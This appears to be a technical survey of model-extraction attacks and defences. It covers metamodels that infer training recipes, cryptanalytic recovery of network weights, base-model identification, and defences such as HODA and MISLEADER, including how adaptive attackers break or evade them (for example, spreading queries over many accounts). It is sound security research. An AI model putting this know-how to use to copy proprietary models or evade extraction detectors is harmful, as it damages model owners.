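An attacker can often learn something about a target's architecture from its answers alone. The optimiser and its settings are harder to identify, and the best results come from an experiment in which the attacker already had the target's training data. Newer methods recover the exact architecture and trained weights of small networks, and an attacker who has those doesn't need to know the training algorithm.

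### Guessing the recipe from the answers

The attacker first trains many models with known training recipes, sends them all the same queries and records their answers. They then train another model, called a *metamodel*, to predict a model's recipe from its answers. Finally, they send the same queries to the target and give its answers to the metamodel, which predicts the target's recipe.

Oh and colleagues tried this in 2017 with 10,000 small networks that they trained to recognise handwritten digits. The training took 40 days on a graphics processor. The networks differed in architecture, optimiser, batch size (the number of examples per training step) and training data. The researchers trained the metamodel on 5,000 networks and tested how well it predicted 12 attributes of 1,000 others. The table shows how often it predicted some of these attributes correctly after 100 queries.

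| Attribute | Chance | Digit images, probabilities returned | Specially designed images, probabilities returned | Digit images, labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small area) | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% | 58.8% |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | 50.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 56.9% |
| Number of convolutional layers | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% | 38.9% |
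| Optimiser | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 36.1% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% | 35.3% |
| Amount of training data | 33.3% | 73.8% | 84.8% | 33.3% |
| Average of all 12 attributes | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% | 39.5% |

The metamodel identified the optimiser more than twice as often as chance when given probabilities, but did little better than chance when given only labels. This is because accurate classifiers nearly all give the same label to an ordinary digit.

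An attacker can learn more from labels by designing the images it submits. Oh and colleagues made an image that classifiers with max pooling tend to label 1 and classifiers without it tend to label 0. In 94.8% of cases, the target's label for that one image correctly indicated whether it used max pooling. A similar image designed to identify the optimiser gave the right answer in only 45.7% of cases.

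The metamodel also worked fairly well on targets unlike the networks it was trained on. When those networks used only SGD or Adam as the optimiser and the targets used RMSprop, it kept 88.5% of its advantage over chance. When the targets also used a larger batch size than any of the training networks, it kept 70.0%. But these scores exclude the attributes on which the targets differed from the training networks. The metamodel could often predict how many layers an RMSprop target had, but the only optimisers it could predict were SGD and Adam.

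Oh and colleagues also tried to identify the architecture family of public ImageNet classifiers. Their metamodel chose the right one of five families 90.4% of the time after 100 queries and 94.8% after 1,000. It had learned from other classifiers in the target's family, so these results don't show it could recognise a new design.

### When the training data is unknown

The digit experiments assume that the attacker has the target's training data, which attackers usually lack. *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a metamodel of this kind on classifiers of photographs, cartoons and sketches. After learning from models trained on cartoons, it predicted about 80% of the attributes of other models trained on cartoons. For models trained on photographs or sketches, it predicted only about 40%, the same as chance.

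One method trains models on several styles of image and looks for patterns in their answers that don't depend on the style. The attacker needs to know the target's classes but not its training images. In seven tests on unfamiliar styles of pictures or digits, the method correctly predicted 48% to 57% of attributes on average, compared with 40% by chance.

Some attributes were still fairly easy to detect. The method correctly predicted whether a target used batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, in 60% to 91% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But it identified the optimiser correctly in only 38% to 47% of cases, compared with 33% by chance.

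### Naming an agent's algorithm

Chen and colleagues' attack on game-playing agents begins by identifying the target's training algorithm. They trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 sequences of actions from each agent. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, then learned to identify the algorithm from up to 200 actions. Its input did not include the game's states or the agents' action probabilities.

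The table shows the classifier's accuracy on Cart-Pole, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The last four rows are for targets whose settings or structure differed from the defaults used in the classifier's training.

| Change to the targets | PPO | DQN | A2C | ACKTR | ACER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default settings) | 99% | 95% | 82% | 82% | 54% | 82.4% |
| Learning rate 50% higher | 98% | 80% | 73% | 86% | 58% | 79% |
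| Learning rate 20% lower | 91% | 72% | 86% | 91% | 52% | 78.4% |
| Twice as many training steps | 83% | 88% | 71% | 87% | 71% | 80% |
| One extra layer | 65% | 96% | 72% | 66% | 59% | 71.6% |

The 82.4% average may be too high. Chen and colleagues split the recorded sequences at random into training and test sets, so sequences from the same agent almost certainly appeared in both. The classifier could therefore have recognised some individual agents instead of their algorithms. The other rows don't have this problem if the altered agents were all new, and their averages of 72% to 80% are still far above chance.

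DQN's default network has one hidden layer and the others have two, but the classifier still recognised 96% of DQN agents when they had a second hidden layer. This suggests it wasn't just detecting the difference in structure. Chen and colleagues attribute DQN's distinctiveness to its being the only value-based algorithm of the five. In Pong, which has six actions instead of two, accuracy was higher overall and the classifier identified every DQN agent.

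The classifier can only output one of its five algorithms, even if the owner used a different one or combined several models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an owner could defend an agent by training it with a secret new algorithm.

### Published details and side channels

An attacker may be able to look up how the target was trained, since developers often describe this in a paper or in a *model card*, a document released with the model. Attackers can also infer the architecture and other training settings from sources such as graphs of the training loss, according to *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026).

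Published details of how a model was trained can be wrong, as they were for the starting weights of some Pythia models. An attacker may find little published about commercial language models, because most providers don't disclose the architecture.

A *side channel* is information that a computer leaks while it works, such as its power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Zhao and colleagues warn that models on edge devices, such as phones and cameras, are exposed to side-channel attacks. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that attackers mainly use side channels to find a model's architecture, because side channels are inefficient for recovering its weights.

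Side channels, such as power use and timing, are also a poor way to discover the training algorithm. When a model answers a query, the computer performs the architecture's calculations with the finished weights. It doesn't run the optimiser, so side channels can reveal the optimiser only if the attacker observes the computer during training.

Response times can reveal information about a model even over the internet. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined response times with token probabilities to estimate the size of language models. Their method, NightVision, first estimates the *hidden dimension*, which is the length of the list of numbers the model uses to calculate a score for every possible next token.

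An attacker can estimate a model's hidden dimension by finding how many prompts it takes before the token scores after any new prompt are a combination of the scores after earlier ones. If the hidden dimension were 3, for example, each token's score would be a weighted sum of three numbers, so the scores after a fourth prompt would be a combination of the scores after the first three, provided those three were independent. Attacks published in 2024 estimated the dimension this way using a setting that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which most providers have since removed or restricted. NightVision needs only the probability of each token the model produces, but it has to sample many times to collect the same tokens after different prompts.

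Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, though they were exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. NightVision estimates depth and the total number of weights from the delay before the first token of a reply, which grows with the size of the model. For models with more than three billion weights, these estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when the estimate of the hidden dimension was accurate.

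These estimates are too rough for an attacker to copy an architecture from, and they are expensive to obtain. Ellis and colleagues found that the estimates took more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens. An attacker also cannot learn the training objective or optimiser from NightVision.

### Identifying the base model

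Someone copying a product built on an open language model has an easier task, because they only have to pick the right model from a list of public ones. They can then download its architecture and pretrained weights, but they still won't know how the company fine-tuned it.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) identified the type of a deployed model from its internal states, the numbers a language model computes while producing its answer. The method made only a few errors, which the researchers attributed to mislabelled models in their data. But most services return only text, so the method works only if the internal states leak, for example when several computers share the work of running one model.

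An attacker who sees only the target's replies could compare them with those of each candidate base model. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) develops the theory behind such comparisons. The method converts each model's responses into lists of numbers, uses these to represent the model as a point, and classifies models by the positions of their points. The paper links the number of queries to the expected error and shows that choosing queries to suit the classification question can reduce the number needed. For identifying a base model, good queries would get answers that differ between candidates but stay much the same despite fine-tuning and a hidden system prompt.

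### Recovering the weights directly

Some attacks calculate the target's weights from its outputs instead of training a surrogate. They use the fact that a ReLU unit outputs zero until its input becomes positive, which puts a bend in the network's output. Take a network with one such unit:

f(x) = 5 × max(0, 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 6)

The output is zero on one side of the line 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 6. On the other side, it rises by 10 when x₁ increases by 1, and by 15 when x₂ increases by 1. An attacker who finds this bend and measures the change in slope learns that the unit's weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. They don't need the exact scale, because they can compensate by adjusting the unit's outgoing weights. In a larger network, they also have to work out which side of the bend each unit is active on.

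The bend would be in the same place whether SGD or Adam had produced these weights, so the attacker doesn't need to know the optimiser, starting weights or training data. The attack also avoids the randomness that limits trained surrogates. An exact copy matches the target's output on every input, so it reproduces watermarks and other behaviour that a trained surrogate might not copy.

However, the attack requires ReLU units, high numerical precision and the target's raw outputs, according to Foerster and colleagues. They extracted a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters (weights and biases) in 98 minutes.

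Until recently, the attacker also had to know the architecture. The attack recovers one layer at a time, but bends from deeper layers appear in the same measurements. Bends from the current layer tend to give the largest groups of matching results, so an attacker who knows the layer has 64 units keeps the 64 largest. Without knowing the layer's width, the attacker can't tell how many groups to keep.

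*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) removed this requirement for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The attack tries layer widths of one, two, three and so on, and checks each guess against the next step of the recovery. If the guess is two units too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly two zeros. A second check compares the network's outputs at selected inputs. These outputs match in the expected way only when the width is correct.

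The largest network for which Shen and colleagues report times had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each and ten outputs, for a total of about 55,000 parameters. The attack recovered its architecture and parameters in 44 minutes using one check and in two and a half hours using the other.

Another September 2026 method, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recovers convolutional architectures. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, to one patch of an image after another. Each recovered set of weights is therefore zero outside a patch, and the pattern of zeros reveals the layout:

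| What the attacker finds in the recovered weights | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The size of the patches | Kernel size |
| The smallest distance between patches | Stride, or how far the kernel moves each time |
| Patches cut off at the edge of the image | Padding with zeros around the image |
| The number of different kernels | Number of output channels |
| Bends where two patches tie for the largest response | Max pooling |
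| Repeated blocks of equal values | Average pooling |

Liu and colleagues combined this with existing attacks that recover the weights. The combined attack worked whether the target returned raw outputs or only labels, and it identified every tested architecture exactly. In one test with raw outputs, the full attack took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. Finding the architecture needed no queries beyond those used to recover the weights.

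The method assumes a simple chain of convolutional layers with ReLU units and optional pooling, followed by fully connected layers. This excludes ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. The test networks were also small, with two or three convolutional layers, whereas the ResNet-34 targets in the classifier experiments had about 21 million weights.

### Which details are worth finding

The easiest details to infer are mostly about architecture. Architecture made little difference to surrogates trained on suitable photographs, but it matters more when the attacker has to invent the queries. Li and colleagues tested such an attack on a digit classifier that was 86.43% accurate. A surrogate with the target's architecture reached 68.46% accuracy, compared with 62.81% for one with the architecture inferred by their method and 45.88% for one with a random architecture.

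The inferred architecture therefore gave three-quarters of the benefit of the true one, although the method predicted only 53% of attributes correctly for targets of this kind. Perhaps a few attributes account for most of the benefit, but a single target is too little evidence to tell. The researchers reported accuracy but not fidelity, which may have improved less.

The metamodel studies did not try to predict several training details that had larger effects in other experiments. Large differences in learning rate greatly reduced the transfer of adversarial examples, but Oh and colleagues trained every digit classifier at the same rate, and Li and colleagues did not include the rate among the attributes they tried to predict. Neither study tried to detect pretraining or to recover the random starting weights and the order of training examples, although matching those two together improved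 fidelity on unusual inputs.

An attacker can fairly easily identify the algorithm used to train an agent if it is on their list of candidate algorithms, but the evidence that using the same algorithm produces a more faithful copy is weak. Identifying the base model of a language-model product is more valuable, because hidden traits passed through number sequences far more often and more strongly when teacher and student shared a base model.

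Trial and error is an alternative to inferring how the target was trained. An attacker with enough compute to train thousands of models for a metamodel could instead train a few dozen surrogates with different recipes on the target's answers and keep the one that agrees with it best. The metamodel is more useful to someone who plans to attack many similar targets, since they can reuse it with about a hundred queries to each.

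## What does hiding training details achieve?

Hiding a training recipe mainly forces an attacker to use more computing time. An attacker who doesn't know the recipe can train several surrogates with different recipes on the same answers from the target, then keep the one that agrees with it best. This usually recovers most of the agreement that a wrong guess would lose. Owners can make copying harder by changing how they train the target or by returning less detailed answers, but some of the defences with impressive results have been tested only against attackers who did not adapt to them.

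### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose that k recipes are equally likely and that using a wrong one lowers the surrogate's fidelity by d points. An attacker who picks one at random will be wrong (k − 1)/k of the time, so on average secrecy costs them

expected loss = d(k − 1)/k

With five possible recipes and a loss of 4 points, that is 3.2 points. If d is instead the number of extra queries needed to make up for a wrong recipe, the formula gives the average number of extra queries.

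A more patient attacker trains a surrogate with each of the five recipes, using the same answers from the target. They hold back 1,000 of their 50,000 queries and keep the surrogate that agrees with the target most often on those. If the right recipe gives 92% fidelity and the others give 88%, the gap is about three standard errors, so the attacker will almost always choose correctly. If the recipes differ by only half a percentage point, the attacker will often choose wrongly but lose only that much fidelity. The table compares the attackers in this invented example.

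| Attacker | Average fidelity lost | Queries | Surrogates trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the recipe | None | 50,000 | 1 |
| Guesses once | 3.2 points | 50,000 | 1 |
| Tries all five | Almost none | 50,000 | 5 |

For small models, the extra training takes little compute. One attack that Xiao and colleagues ran with real images took about 3.4 hours on Fashion-MNIST and 11 hours on CIFAR-10, so five attempts would take roughly 17 and 57 hours. Five attempts at a language model with billions of weights would take much more compute.

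The loss of fidelity from a wrong guess also varies. In the same attack, using a different architecture from the target's lowered fidelity by 17 points on Fashion-MNIST but not at all on CIFAR-10. A mismatch can even increase fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues copied the small SimpleNet target more faithfully with a pretrained ResNet-34 than with another SimpleNet, so discovering and matching the target's recipe would have given an attacker a less faithful surrogate.

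Owners usually can't assume the recipes are equally likely, either. If the attacker's best guess is right with probability p, the expected loss is d(1 − p), and a popular architecture is often a good guess. The target's answers can improve the guess further. Oh and colleagues' metamodel identified which of three optimisers a digit classifier was trained with 79% of the time from probabilities, but only 36% from labels. The expected loss from not knowing the optimiser would therefore fall from 0.67d to 0.21d with probabilities, but only to 0.64d with labels. Returning less detailed answers is a good first step for an owner who wants to keep the recipe secret.

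Hiding training details may protect a target more against an attacker who has to invent the queries, because queries tailored to one surrogate may be less useful for another. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 separately for five architectures would take 100 million queries instead of 20 million. Matching the architecture also seems to help most in attacks with invented queries.

### Which secrets are worth keeping

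In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should have to be secret, because users can easily replace a stolen key. Training details would make a poor key, because employees know them and changing them means training the model again. Owners also often publish some of them. According to Xiao and colleagues, AWS Marketplace and Huawei AI Gallery list the architectures and optimiser settings of models they offer. Even an unpublished architecture may not stay secret, since Liu and colleagues worked out the architectures of small convolutional networks from their outputs.

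The random seed is the training detail most like a cryptographic key. The computer uses this number to generate the starting weights and the order of training examples. If the owner picks the seed at random from about 4.3 billion possibilities (2³²), an attacker can't train a surrogate for each. But many programmers use 0 or 42, which an attacker would try first.

Keeping the random seed secret does little to protect the target model. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiment, giving the surrogate the same starting weights and training data order as the target hardly affected how often their predictions matched on test images. An attacker would also need the target's training data to make use of the order.

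*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, assumes that attackers may know the target's model family but not watermark rules, secret keys or detector thresholds. Attackers can still try to weaken a watermark by paraphrasing the target's replies, or translating them into French and back, before training on them. The benchmark also measures how faithfully the surrogate copies the target, since rewriting the replies may remove behaviour the attacker wanted to copy.

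### Secret algorithms and random behaviour

Chen and colleagues suggest two defences based on secrecy or confusion for the owner of a game-playing agent, but they tested neither. One is to train the agent with a secret new algorithm, which their classifier would not be able to identify. The other is to make the agent's behaviour more random.

An attacker doesn't have to identify the secret algorithm. By Chen and colleagues' estimate, imitating an agent once takes about the same resources as training a new one, and with the right algorithm a couple of attempts are usually enough. Trying each of five known algorithms twice would take about the same resources as training ten agents, far fewer than the 250 they used to build the classifier. If all five failed, the attacker could still try behavioural cloning, which needs no reinforcement-learning algorithm. The owner, meanwhile, has to invent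 an algorithm that works as well as the established ones.

Random behaviour can hurt an agent's customers more than it hinders attackers trying to copy the agent. Suppose an agent with two possible actions takes the better one 80% of the time. An attacker who sees it act five times in the same situation can identify the better action 94% of the time by choosing the more common one. With enough recordings, the attacker could build a better agent than the one on sale. In practice, situations seldom repeat exactly, so the attacker would have to group similar ones. Random behaviour is a bigger obstacle to an attacker who wants to predict each of the target's moves.

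*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) tested a more careful way to disrupt copying. The owner trains several policies together so that they perform well but a copy of their combined behaviour performs badly. For example, a delivery robot might have two policies that go round opposite sides of a pond. A copy trained on recordings of both might switch routes halfway or head for the water.

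In simulations, the copies did over five times worse than the optimal policy on average, and they still did poorly even with many more recordings. This defence hides which policy is acting, but it doesn't rely on hiding the training algorithm. An attacker who knows about the defence may be able to sort the recordings by route and copy only one policy.

### Answering from several architectures

Cheng and colleagues applied a related idea to image classifiers. Their defence, MISLEADER, replaces the original target with a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a DenseNet-121, and averages the three networks' probabilities. They mixed architectures partly because a single defended network was easiest to copy using a surrogate with the same architecture.

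They also train each network to resist copying. A simulated attacker trains a surrogate on the network's answers to distorted versions of the training images, for instance with altered colours or cropped edges. The network then adjusts its own weights to reduce

loss = disagreement with the original target − λ × disagreement with the simulated surrogate

The first part keeps the answers useful to customers, the second makes them harder to learn from, and λ sets the balance between the two.

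The table shows surrogate accuracy with and without the defence. For invented queries, it gives the accuracy of ResNet-18, which was always the most accurate of three surrogate architectures.

| Attack | No defence | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, invented queries, probabilities | 87.36% | 40.70% |
| CIFAR-10, invented queries, labels | 84.67% | 71.04% |
| CIFAR-10, real images | 85.39% | 54.85% |
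| CIFAR-100, invented queries, probabilities | 58.72% | 15.28% |
| CIFAR-100, invented queries, labels | 72.57% | 55.82% |
| CIFAR-100, real images | 53.04% | 28.76% |

The defence did not reduce accuracy for customers. The defended service correctly classified 95.46% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 94.91% for the original target, and 78.15% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 76.71%. However, the owner has to run three networks for every query.

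Cheng and colleagues say that MISLEADER lowers surrogates' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 42 to 47 points when the service returns probabilities, but their own results show a drop of only 35 points for MobileNetV2. More importantly, an attacker who receives probabilities can keep only the most likely label and use the label attack instead. On CIFAR-10 this would produce a surrogate with 71.04% accuracy instead of 40.70%. The gap to the best surrogate of an undefended service would then be about 16 points rather than 47. On CIFAR-100 it would be 17 points. Not every attacker can use the label attack, though, because its generator first has to learn from pictures of unrelated classes.

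The results don't show how much of the protection comes from mixing architectures, because all three networks were also trained to resist copying. The protection evidently doesn't depend on keeping the architectures secret, since the surrogates used the same three. But each surrogate was a single network, and an attacker who knew about the defence could average three networks of the same kinds. Cheng and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work.

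### Training weights that are harder to recover

Xiao and colleagues tried to make a target harder to learn by giving it larger weights. Theory suggests that an attacker needs more examples to recover a network with larger weights. Their method adds a term to the loss that shrinks as the weights grow:

loss = ordinary error + φ / (total size of the weight matrices in some randomly chosen layers)

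The number φ sets how strongly training favours large weights. The next table shows surrogates' fidelity with and without the defence when attackers used the target's architecture.

| Attack | Query images | Fashion-MNIST, no defence | Fashion-MNIST, defended | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Invented | 58.63% | 16.10% | 91.35% | 79.52% |
| MAZE | Invented | 71.47% | 58.36% | 68.82% | 61.02% |
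| ActiveThief | Real | 78.07% | 65.92% | 83.54% | 83.39% |

The defence lowered the target's own accuracy by 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST and 1.8 on CIFAR-10. It greatly weakened one attack on Fashion-MNIST, but had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used real images. Xiao and colleagues also tested it against their own improved attacks. It cut the fidelity of the improved DFME attack on Fashion-MNIST from 94.32% to 29.51%, but that of the improved ActiveThief attack on CIFAR-10 by only two points. These attacks were not designed to counter the defence. An attacker who knew of it might, for example, start the surrogate with larger weights.

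Another training defence failed once attackers studied how it worked. Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend in 2025 to protect against attacks that calculate a network's weights from the bends in its output. It adds a penalty during training that pulls the weights of different units closer together. They expected similar units to switch on at the same time, so that an attacker's measurements would mix several units' weights. The attacks that existed then could not extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

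Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the attacks failed for a different reason. When they took small enough steps around a bend, two first-layer units never switched together in any of six protected networks. The measurements were fine, but the attack grouped them wrongly because it treated two measurements as coming from the same unit if enough of their weight ratios matched, even when the rest were very different.

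Two units with weights (1, 2, 3, 9) and (1, 2, 3, 4) share three of their four weights, so a rule that requires three matches would treat them as one unit. Wu and colleagues' rule instead rescales the second set of weights to fit the first as closely as possible, then compares all four. The remaining difference is 35% of the size of the first set, whereas two accurate measurements of one unit would leave almost none. A second check compares the units' biases.

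This one change raised the share of first-layer units the attack recovered from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with errors of at most about one part in 5 million. The networks were small, with 8 to 64 units in each hidden layer, and the tests covered only the first layer. But that is the layer the defence was protecting, and an attacker has to recover it before attacking the next.

### A base model attackers cannot obtain

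For a language-model product, the base model may be the most useful training detail to withhold, because hidden traits usually pass more easily between models built on the same base. A company that trains its own base model and keeps the weights private forces an attacker to build the surrogate from a different one.

No experiment has tested hiding training details as a defence, and it would not stop an attacker from copying ordinary skills through ordinary questions. Hidden preferences also passed between different base models when the student saw the teacher's probabilities. The owner also has to stop attackers from fine-tuning the base model as well as downloading it, because Cloud and colleagues created matched students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

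Most companies can't afford to train a base model from scratch. They could build on an open model without saying which, but an attacker can compare the product's replies with those of the few dozen likely candidates. Secrecy may also break the model's licence. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires products built on the model to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". A company could instead train an open model further on private text before fine-tuning it, which would move its weights away from the public ones, though how far they would have to move is unknown.

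### Testing against an attacker who knows the recipe

If a defence works only while attackers don't know how the target was trained, a leak or a lucky guess can remove the protection. Testing it against an attacker who knows these details shows how much protection would be left. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) test a method for detecting extraction against an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training settings and uses both for the surrogate.

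The HODA method uses the fact that a network in training settles on labels for easy images early and for difficult ones late. The owner saves 11 versions of the target during training and uses them to see how early each new query's label settled. People who use a classifier for its intended purpose send many easy images, while attackers who rely on other pictures send few.

After 100 queries per user, HODA identified every simulated attacker across four types of attack and wrongly flagged 0.02% of ordinary users. Real ordinary users would be harder to tell apart from attackers, because the simulated ordinary users sent images from the same collection that the target had trained on.

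Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about HODA and had 1,000 ordinary images to mix in with their own. An attacker who uses ordinary images for 90% of queries needs ten times as many queries in total. HODA still detected most such attacks when it monitored queries for longer, but not reliably when the target was a CIFAR-10 classifier and the attacker used other public photographs. The researchers argue that an attacker who doesn't have the target model can't tell which images are easy for it to classify. But they cite evidence that different networks learn images in a similar order, so a surrogate might provide a rough guide to which ones are easy.

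### Limits on queries and answers

All of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' surrogates used the target's training recipe, so their results also show how much fidelity an attacker who knows the recipe loses when the service returns only labels. The table gives fidelity after 50,000 queries with real images.

| Target | Query images | Probabilities | Labels | Fidelity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.36% | 67.98% | 13.4 points |
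| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 80.18% | 72.43% | 7.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 54.59% | 24.72% | 29.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 64.90% | 34.58% | 30.3 points |

Withholding the model's probabilities hinders an attacker who has real images much more than most architecture mismatches do. The attacker also can't recover those probabilities by training more surrogates. But withholding them also prevents honest customers from learning how confident the model is, which can matter a great deal in fields such as medicine.

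Limiting the number of queries can have a similar effect. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, cutting queries from 45,000 to 1,000 lowered the fidelity of a pretrained ResNet-18 copy of the SimpleNet target by about 10 points, and that of a SimpleNet copy trained from scratch by about 40.

Attackers can evade both limits and detectors by opening more accounts. HODA assumes that each user has one account, but an attacker with 506 accounts could make 50,000 queries without any account reaching 100. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the copying Anthropic reported involved over 16 million interactions from 24,000 accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, so a limit of 1,000 would not have stopped a typical account. A limit of 99 would have forced the companies to open over 160,000 accounts, but it would also have turned away many ordinary customers.

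Developers of language models can also withhold part of each answer. OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning but hides the exact steps, which can contain information missing from the final answer. To study how much the steps add, OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained only on what users normally see, and the other was also trained on the exact reasoning.

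The version with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After further training, it stayed ahead with the most computing power tested but fell behind with less. Hiding the reasoning may therefore delay a determined copier more than it stops them.

OpenAI tested whether attackers who adapt could recover its models' hidden reasoning. Automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

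### Who else needs the details

Secrecy also affects people who don't want to copy the model. Researchers need to know a target's training recipe to train a matching independent baseline. They also need access to find mistakes, such as the incorrect description of some Pythia models' starting weights. Developers who train on another model's output have a safety reason to ask whether it shares a base model with their own, since their model could then pick up hidden traits they may not want.

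Regulators and auditors can examine a training recipe without making it public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation covering the architecture, number of parameters, training methods and main design choices. Providers must give it to the AI Office on request, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build on a model are entitled to a shorter version, which includes the architecture and number of parameters but not the training methods. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

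California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. Another Californian law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Neither law requires a developer to publish the architecture, optimiser or starting weights.

A copier could get the architecture of a model sold in the EU by posing as a customer who is building a product with it. This would rarely help with a large language model, because most attackers fine-tune an open model instead of building one from scratch. The public summaries of training data could be more useful, since a copier could use them to choose queries, and in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments the source of the queries mattered more than the choice between similar architectures. But if a summary lists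 only broad categories such as public websites, books and code, a copier learns almost nothing they would not have guessed.
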